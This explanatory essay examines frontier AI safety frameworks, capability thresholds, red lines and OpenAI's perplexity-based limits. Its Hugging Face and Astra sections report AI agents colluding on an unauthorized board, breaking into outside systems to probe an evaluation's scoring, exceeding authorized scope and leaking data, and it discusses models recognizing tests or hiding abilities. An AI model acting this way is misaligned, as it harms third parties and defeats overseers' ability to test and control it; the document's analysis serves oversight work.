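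### Three ways to attach safeguards

In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of threshold that companies use in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" identifies a model that could contribute to extreme harm if the company released it without more safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the company can train or deploy the model with the safeguards in place. For instance, a model might cross a biological capability threshold in March, fail the deployment test in April because testers keep getting around its filters, and pass in June with better filters.

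Companies have described the capabilities in much more detail than the conditions for going ahead. Amazon asks whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", and OpenAI asks whether they "sufficiently minimize" them. Meta's decision depends partly on how it plans to release the model, so it could approve a model for use on its own servers but refuse to release the same model for download.

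#### Anthropic: from safety levels to arguments

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels and originally used them to classify both models and the protections they needed. In October 2024, it limited the term to the protections and created separate capability thresholds to determine when each set of protections was required. It also replaced much of the detail about specific controls with descriptions of what the protections had to achieve.

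In February 2026, Anthropic stopped prescribing sets of controls for future abilities, having found such lists "overly rigid". It still calls its existing protections ASL-3. For future models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that certain people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The list of people grows with the capability:

- for known biological and chemical weapons, individual users and fairly small teams;
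- for novel weapons, well-resourced and well-staffed groups;
- for automated research, any user, including teams backed by leading states, and malicious employees with the highest level of access.

The last of these would require controls that even Anthropic's chief executive could not get around.

The case for using arguments rather than lists of defenses is that nobody knows which defenses will work against attacks that don't exist yet, and a company could install everything on an old list and still be vulnerable. But outsiders can check a list much more easily. Someone has to judge whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like.

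#### OpenAI: protection before release, or during development

OpenAI rates an ability High if it significantly increases existing threats, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. This makes sense because someone could steal a Critical model before release, or the model could cause harm on its own while developers are testing it.

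OpenAI's framework describes example safeguards for its High threshold but none for Critical. The company promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so writing the standard would not be enough for OpenAI to resume work.

#### Google: a lower level with a lighter response

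In April 2026, Google added "tracked" capability levels below its critical ones. One covers models that create a material risk of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks causing significant but not severe harm. The other covers models with enough situational awareness and ability to avoid basic oversight that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

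A model at a tracked level already poses a danger that Google has to assess and, where necessary, reduce, whereas Google's alert thresholds only warn that a model may be approaching a critical level. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only at the critical levels.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, welcomed the tracked levels and the increase in recommended security for misuse, from RAND level 2 to 2+. It mainly criticized Google for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, or who could block a release.

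At the tracked level for avoiding oversight, Google can accept the risk without further safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. But a model that is good at avoiding oversight may also be good at hiding those propensities during tests, so Google would be relying on less trustworthy evidence.

The companies also differ on when safeguards other than security are due:

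| Level | Release | Use inside the company | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | yes | for large-scale use of cyber models, on the stricter reading | no |
| OpenAI, Critical | yes | yes | yes |
| Google, critical levels for misuse | yes | no | no |
| Google, critical levels for AI research | yes | for high-risk uses | no |

### Safeguards that one company may be unable to provide

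At the highest levels, the recommended safeguards may be more than any single company can provide. Google recommends RAND security level 4 for models that can automate its researchers' work, and Anthropic recommends roughly the same for novel weapons and automated research. Neither promises to reach it alone. If a company cannot provide the safeguards for a threshold, it has to either stop or ignore the threshold.

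Part of the difficulty is technical. For automated research, Anthropic plans "moonshot" projects to look for unprecedented ways of protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it doesn't yet know how to do this. Isolating the weights would also slow down the researchers who use them every day. The other part is competition, since a company could pay for level 4 and a thief could still take a similar model from a rival.

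An agreement between developers could help with both. Anthropic would base its security requirements on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so companies or countries that joined one would no longer have to defend against each other. Each developer would need less security as more of the capable attackers joined. But this works only if members can verify that the others are complying, and a hostile state that stayed outside could keep the required security at level 4.

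In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that point have security of about level 4, but it had itself committed only to research on reaching that level, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and outside review.

OpenAI now also wants common standards, arguing that they would keep developers that put safety first from losing out to competitors, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company said its own pause in September had weakened its competitive position.

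### Astra, August to September 2026

Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's rule for Critical abilities. OpenAI had already tightened its research systems after other models of its own broke into Hugging Face in July. It had stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber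 concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

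OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and declared on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical. Working with experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and began releasing the model days later. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

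OpenAI said its safeguards had to deal with both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. To check for unauthorized actions, it built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard tasks and the opportunity to attack decoy systems instead. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, although Astra may have recognized the decoys as a test.

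#### Were the safeguards ready?

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still using the April version when Astra arrived. It spent August defining and building the protections it had said a Critical model would need during development. By then, it had already trained Astra far enough to raise the question of whether the model needed them.

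It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise to halt. It paused the Astra work that fell short of the new requirements but let other work continue, so it slowed the work rather than halting it. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. By the time it did, it had safeguards it considered sufficient, so it had arguably met the condition for ending a halt.

If a company can wait until its safeguards are ready before declaring that a model has reached a capability level, its promise to halt development may never take effect. OpenAI could close this gap by halting as soon as it cannot rule out a Critical ability. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for helping novices make weapons. Halting this early would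 sometimes stop work on models that turn out to be safe enough. OpenAI's current rules reduce the gap somewhat, because they require extra safeguards for models that it *forecasts* will reach Critical.

Safeguards for release did exist, but outsiders had no published standard to judge them against. OpenAI described what the safeguards had to achieve in the same announcement that declared Astra Critical.

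The Hugging Face incident also shows why safeguards tied to release can come too late. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the break-in, but the models that broke out were running in an internal evaluation without them.

OpenAI has since extended its requirements for development. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. By November 18, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It also considered training frontier models without live internet access to be responsible.

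ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organizations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

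## Absolute red lines on development and behavior

OpenAI rated Astra Critical but released it once it had safeguards it considered sufficient. A red line would have prohibited the release, because red lines apply however good the safeguards are.

A red line can restrict what a model is able to do, what it tends to do (its propensity), or what people use it for. For example, a government could ban models that are able to break into hospital networks, ban models that tend to break into networks without instructions, or ban people from using a model to attack hospitals. The ban on ability would also take a useful tool away from the hospitals' own security staff. The ban on use would leave dangerous models in circulation and punish people only after an attack. The ban on propensity targets the worrying behavior and leaves the useful ability alone, but it is the hardest to check in advance.

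### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a statement proposing five red lines. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

| Subject | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the line restricts |
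|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Ability |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | Behavior |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Effect on users |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Ability |
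| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Ability |

Small changes in wording can turn a limit on what an AI system is able to do into a limit on what it does. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the first line as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval", omitting the words "be able to" before "copy". Under that wording, a company could comply by building a model that can copy itself and preventing it from doing so. Even the original is ambiguous, since a model in a well-secured data center may be unable to copy itself there but able to elsewhere.

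The Beijing red line on weapons is close to the thresholds companies use for models that help novices with weapons. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were selling models that they treated as capable of giving such help, with filters to block it. Whether these models cross the line depends on whether it applies to them with or without their filters.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it at its launch, including Hinton, Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call did not set specific lines, although its organizers suggested examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons and self-replication. That probably helped it attract signatures, but it left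 governments the hardest part, deciding where to draw the lines. On November 30, 2026, a month before the deadline, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were still asking developers and lawmakers to agree on limits.

### What the EU already forbids

The EU's AI Act contains legally binding red lines, and almost all of them concern use. Since February 2025, it has prohibited companies and public bodies from selling or using AI for:

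- manipulating people, or exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality;
- building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately;
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
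- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026.

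Regulators can enforce these rules because they can find evidence of a forbidden use, such as a camera system in a classroom or an app that undresses people in photographs, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But the Act's prohibitions set no limit on a model's general ability. For the most capable models, the Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is closer to a threshold than to a ban.

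The exceptions also show that legal prohibitions are rarely absolute. Police may use real-time identification to search for a kidnapped child or prevent a terrorist attack, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Lawmakers evidently thought a total ban would do too much harm.

### The case for a ban and the case against

A ban makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible and nobody knows a safeguard that works. Capability thresholds depend on developers being able to build adequate protection in time, but Anthropic is still looking for ways to protect models that automate AI research from the best-resourced attackers. A developer can fix a bad filter after the first misuse, but a loss of control over AI systems might leave nobody able to fix the problem.

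Another advantage of a ban is that the same rule applies to every company. Companies don't have to compare the quality of their safeguards, and none can argue that its own are good enough to justify going ahead. A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fully automated AI research would bring benefits of $500 billion a year, that an adequate safeguard is three years away, and that going ahead now carries some chance of a permanent catastrophe costing $200 trillion. Banning the research until the safeguard is ready would forgo $1.5 trillion in benefits, so the ban is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.75%. Supporters and opponents could agree on everything else and still disagree about whether the chance is 0.5% or 5%. Deciding whether to adopt a ban therefore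 requires the kind of estimate that the ban is supposed to spare companies from relying on. Supporters can answer that many people would refuse to put a price on a permanent catastrophe.

### What AI researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss AI systems that automate AI research, and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

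Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with putting them into practice. Almost all favored transparency measures, and five clearly preferred these to rigid thresholds, often before being asked to compare the two.

A forecaster at a nonprofit pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger. It is hard to measure whether a system has crossed a line like "no autonomous self-improvement", and a benchmark score that is easy to measure may have little to do with the feared intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human help.

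Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. A researcher at a frontier company said it would be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance or authoritarian control. The forbidden activity is also hard to define, because programmers already use software to make other software more efficient.

The third objection was about timing, since a line that takes effect too early blocks useful work and one that takes effect too late is useless. One researcher at a frontier company suggested that society might reach automated AI research and find that it was "not that big of a deal", in which case the ban would have done harm. The researcher expected any fixed threshold to look silly in hindsight.

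The study is better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view. The sample was small and not random, only one in seven invitees took part, and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The first author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions into them.

Field and colleagues defined a red line for participants as a limit that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments" if crossed. A capability threshold that triggered a three-month pause would fit that definition, so some participants may have been supporting or opposing something much milder than a permanent ban.

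Transparency also helps only if someone can act on what it reveals. Many participants expected companies to keep models that are good at AI research for internal use, which strengthens the case for mandatory reporting. But if a report showed that a company had automated its research, the government would still have to decide whether to stop it.

### Lines on what a model tends to do

Anthropic has come closest to a threshold for misaligned behavior with its rule on sabotage. Whether the rule applies depends on how heavily people rely on a system, what it can access and what it can do, whether or not Anthropic finds that the model is inclined to commit sabotage. The model's inclinations matter afterward, when Anthropic has to argue that sabotage is unlikely. The threshold is not a red line, because the company may continue if its argument is good enough.

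This order makes sense because a developer can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks a tendency. A single break-in to a test network shows that a model has the ability, but a model that has behaved well in 1,000 tests may still misbehave in the next one.

Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 1 task out of 10,000. A developer that runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will exceed its instructions about 100 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

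Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, the developer needs about 300,000 clean tests, and if it recognizes all of them, no number is enough. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them, and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well.

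A model can also hide an ability, but developers can counter this by training the model on the task and seeing how well it then performs. Training is much less useful for revealing a propensity, because it can change the propensity being measured.

#### Red lines for a model's values

Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, proposes looking for dangerous tendencies in how a model ranks values. Lee argues that developers can never list every harmful output in advance, but can measure the priorities that make harmful outputs more likely. A single red line such as "power must not be among the model's top five values" would then cover many situations.

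Lee, who runs the Swiss nonprofit AI Integrity Organization, gave seven models scenarios in which they had to choose between two of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and concern for the welfare of all people. Similar tests covered which kinds of evidence and which sources the models trusted. All the tests together had about 397,000 questions. Each value appeared in 3,780 scenarios per model, and its score was the share of those scenarios in which the model chose it.

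Lee then defined 27 warning signals, including these:

| Signal | What triggers it | What the seven models did |
|---|---|---|
| Power elevation | Power ranks in the top five values | All ranked it ninth or tenth |
| Security absolutism | The model chooses security at least 95% of the time | One did, at 96.6% |
| Universalism collapse | Concern for everyone's welfare ranks below fifth | All ranked it in the top three |
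| Government source absolutism | The model chooses government sources at least 90% of the time | One did, at 93% |

OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano chose security 96.6% of the time and triggered eight signals. Four of the other six models triggered almost none.

An auditor could repeat these tests easily, which is an advantage over judging individual answers. But Lee acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the link between a model's ranking and its behavior in ordinary use. A model might choose "security" in a questionnaire and still ignore it when working on its own. Its choices in artificial scenarios could also change if it recognized that it was being tested.

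Another weakness is that Lee set many of the cut-offs by looking for departures from what most of the seven models do, so a harmful priority that all of them shared would look normal. Lee calls the signals red lines, but they are indicators, because triggering one leads to closer assessment, not a ban.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In the break-in at Hugging Face, a model's behavior crossed a line before anyone had recognized the tendency. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's independent investigation, published on August 26, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less interested in stealing the answers.

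The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

A ban on unauthorized break-ins would clearly have covered this attack. The Beijing line on cyberattacks might not have, because it applies only to systems able to cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and people could dispute whether this attack showed that ability. The simpler rule is better here because it applies regardless of the agents' goals or the damage they did.

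But neither rule would have prevented the attack unless someone had discovered the tendency beforehand. More than half of the agents took part, so finding it would not have required 30,000 tests. OpenAI needed a test like the one with decoy systems that it built afterward. Developers can test only for situations they think of, and tests of a single agent may miss how agents behave together.

A rule about behavior can still be useful after a violation, because it could require a company to stop running the models, report the incident and show that it has fixed the cause before continuing. This may be enough after a break-in that the victim can recover from, but not after an irreversible catastrophe, which is why supporters of red lines often also want to limit what models are able to do.

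### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Two months later, on September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A hypothetical example would be a model that has permission to check one server for flaws but also probes the server next to it.

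The decision concerned the model's propensity to exceed its authorization, and OpenAI had no published line that required it. Its High and Critical thresholds are based on ability, and none specifies how often a model may exceed its authorization. The company therefore had to judge whether the model was reliable enough. It decided cautiously, at considerable commercial cost, but outsiders can't tell what failure rate it found or what rate it would have accepted.

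OpenAI could publish a maximum violation rate, such as 1 in 10,000 tasks. The rate would have to account for severity, because looking up a public web page without permission is much less serious than breaking into a bank. However, a violation that looks minor can still have consequences. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes one of the incidents behind OpenAI's September pause, in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task and caused a leak. A rule of zero violations would avoid choosing a rate but might block every model.

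Holding back one model also doesn't stop development. The scores OpenAI published on November 22 included results for a GPT-6.2 model and a more advanced internal model.

### OpenAI's movable limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present such limits as a way to preserve human control, but insist that developers should keep building smarter AI. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

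Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what their models do, which makes sense because testing alone can establish little about a model's tendencies.

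#### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. The idea comes from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. For each token, the model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the correct one. If *p* is that probability, then

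*log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all tokens*

If a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 90%, 10% and 80% to the correct token in four successive predictions, the average of −ln(*p*) is 0.83. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, or 2.3, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

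Pachocki's case for the measure is that most new abilities come from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict data. Developers later bring out those abilities with other techniques. He published the scores at which OpenAI had noticed new abilities:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
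| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | about 2.0 | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects further abilities to emerge in the last range but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

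A limit on perplexity is a reasonable response to abilities that nobody can predict. A biological threshold works only if someone has thought of the danger and designed a test for it, while a perplexity limit would stop a model before anyone knew what it could do. For the same reason, nobody can derive the limit from a tolerable level of harm. A limit of 0.70 would be a decision to stop and investigate before developing models with unfamiliar abilities, and there would be little reason to prefer it to 0.72.

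#### How well would the measure work?

Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki himself listing four weaknesses of the score. Companies calculate it from different data, it does not correspond to any task people care about, it misses improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

The most serious omission is later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and became much better at hacking challenges. A limit on perplexity would have registered almost none of this. It could also encourage companies to stay just above the limit and put their effort into later training.

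The lowest possible score matters for spacing the limits. It is above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable. If it were 0.60 (an invented figure), improving from 0.99 to 0.91 would close about a fifth of the remaining gap, while improving from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total of 800 on the logarithmic scale. If one company's software splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 900, the first model scores 0.80 and the second 0.89. If the red line were a score below 0.85, only the first model would cross it. Developers could fix this by measuring per character on a shared set of documents, but they would have to keep those documents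 out of every company's training data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers different laboratories' scores not directly comparable. According to InfoCom, outsiders can't currently verify OpenAI's own figures, which come from internal code.

Even critics see some value in the measure. Mowshowitz thinks that comparing successive models from the same company would be useful even before anyone works out how to compare models from different companies. A METR researcher he quotes considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

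OpenAI proposes to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, but perplexity does not measure this because its scale has no agreed point that represents human ability. A score of 0.70 does not show whether a model is slightly or vastly better than a human scientist. The other evaluations would have to supply that comparison, and OpenAI has not settled which ones to use.

#### Can a red line move?

OpenAI's limit is a capability threshold, not a red line, because a developer could cross it after showing adequate safeguards. It is stricter than most thresholds because it could stop a company from training a more capable model at all and would apply to the whole industry.

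OpenAI's proposal contains one statement that resembles a red line. Anews reports that the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that it asks other developers to make the same commitment. No safeguard would make giving up control acceptable. But OpenAI has not said how anyone would recognize that humanity was about to lose control, so the promise can't yet stop a particular training run. The perplexity limit could stop one once developers agree on a number, but they could later change the number.

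A limit that can move may still be firm, depending on who can move it and what they must show first. Governments can amend a treaty, for example, but no government can do so alone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal leaves the milestone, its measurement and its verification unspecified. If each company could decide for itself that its monitoring was good enough, the limit would stop binding a company as soon as it wanted to continue, whereas if rivals or a regulator had to agree, the limit would work as a ban until they did.

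OpenAI has not settled how to enforce the limits or what governments should do. In an essay published the same day, Amodei proposes a larger role for government. He wants Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of models that have become too powerful to contain easily, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

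## Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

OpenAI's proposed limits combine a fixed number with judgment, because a developer could exceed the number once someone had judged its safeguards sufficient. Most thresholds mix the two. Under a purely fixed rule, a company would automatically hold back any model that reached a set score, while under pure case-by-case judgment it would weigh all the evidence about each model before deciding whether to hold it back.

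Lawyers call these two approaches rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that they differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators do this in advance for a rule, while a judge does it after someone has acted for a standard. Writing a rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same situation will come up thousands of times, as speeding does.

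By that argument, frontier AI is poorly suited to fixed rules, because a company makes only a few major release decisions a year and each concerns a model with new abilities. But an AI company that applies its own standard has a large stake in the outcome, unlike a judge in a speeding case. A court can also wait until after an accident to judge what happened, which would be too late to prevent the harm from a pandemic.

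Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, advised governments to begin with broad principles for frontier AI and add specific rules over time. They assumed that the risks are changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are better placed than regulators to improve them. Under these conditions, they argued, detailed rules would soon go out of date and encourage companies to follow the letter of the rules rather than improve safety.

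They also assumed that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, so they recommended close oversight by regulators and third parties. A company that writes a broad standard for itself and judges its own compliance follows their advice on flexibility but not on oversight.

### What a rule buys and what it costs

Suppose a company publicly promises to delay any model that scores above 60 on a virology test until outside testers have spent a month trying to break its filters. A week before launch, a new model scores 64. An employee who wants a delay only has to point to the score, while an executive who wants to launch on schedule would have to break the promise. Outsiders can check the score, and governments and rivals know in advance what the company should do.

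The same rule could easily give the wrong result. The model may have scored 64 because it is good at exam questions, in which case the delay achieves nothing. Another model might score 58 and be released immediately, although it can run laboratory equipment, a skill the test doesn't measure. A year later, every model might score above 60.

When a threshold is fixed, the people running the test know the consequences of crossing it, which can put pressure on them to keep the score below it. They can do this without cheating, by deciding that a disputed answer was wrong or that an unusual setup shouldn't count, and each decision may be defensible. Case-by-case judgment moves this pressure from the measurement to the conclusion, where outsiders have more trouble seeing it.

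### Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

A company can make two mistakes about a threshold. It can add safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, which is a false alarm, or leave them off a model that does, which is a miss. Suppose a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, and *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when

*50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)*

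which means when *p* is greater than 1/51, or about 2%.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Chance of a crossing that justifies acting |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 50 times | 2% |
| 500 times | 0.2% |

A company that waits to add safeguards until a model has more likely than not crossed a threshold treats missing a crossing and adding them needlessly as equally bad. If missing a crossing is much worse, the company should add the safeguards unless it can rule a crossing out. This is a compromise between a rule and a standard, because the safeguards are the fixed default and the company uses judgment only to decide whether a model is exempt.

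Requiring safeguards unless a company can rule out that its model has crossed a threshold also gives the company a reason to test well, because careless testing would oblige it to adopt safeguards it may not need. If safeguards were required only after proof of a crossing, a company could avoid them by testing carelessly and finding nothing.

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before testing, that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and that 80% of models below the threshold would score low on the test. If only 5% of models above the threshold would score low, a low score cuts the chance that the model has crossed it to 1.5%, and the company can leave the safeguards off. But if poor prompting, or a model that holds back, raises that 5% to 20%, a low score leaves a 6% chance, and the company should turn the safeguards on.

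The 2% figure applies to a fairly cheap safeguard, such as a filter. If a pause cost 20 times as much as a filter and prevented the same harm, it would be justified only above a 29% chance. The figure also depends on who calculates it, because the company pays for false alarms while the public suffers most of the harm from a miss. A company that counted only a tenth of that harm would wait for a 17% chance before adding even the filter.

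Anthropic took this approach in May 2025 when it applied precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4, and it later reported that they had proved feasible at reasonable cost. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biology, and again when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that either model had reached the threshold.

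A company may take precautions based on evidence that is too weak to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to press other companies and governments to act. But its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. They passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had enough evidence to justify its own filters but not to make a strong case for industry-wide action.

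### The promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put protections in place in time, a commitment that went further than filters. It removed this promise in version 3.0 of its policy, on February 24, 2026. Semafor described the old policy as a "binary trigger" and quoted a board member who compared it to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Committing to a fixed rule in advance can be compared to Odysseus having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. He ordered the crew to ignore him if he begged to be released. No one could hold Anthropic to its policy in the same way, because the company could rewrite it.

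Anthropic's policy was also less binding than many people thought. In their assessment for GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace an escape clause through the policy's versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

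#### Why Anthropic removed it

Anthropic argued that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers, and it also gave practical reasons. It said the protections it had sketched for its highest levels might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's judgment that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It had also hoped for government help by this point, but federal action had been slow.

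Another reason was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because doing so would have brought very expensive safeguards or a pause. The public could therefore have received a misleading picture of the risk. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company loses little by admitting that it can't rule this out if it only has to add a filter, but if it has to accept a pause that costs $1 billion a month, it has a strong financial incentive to settle every arguable point in favor of no crossing.

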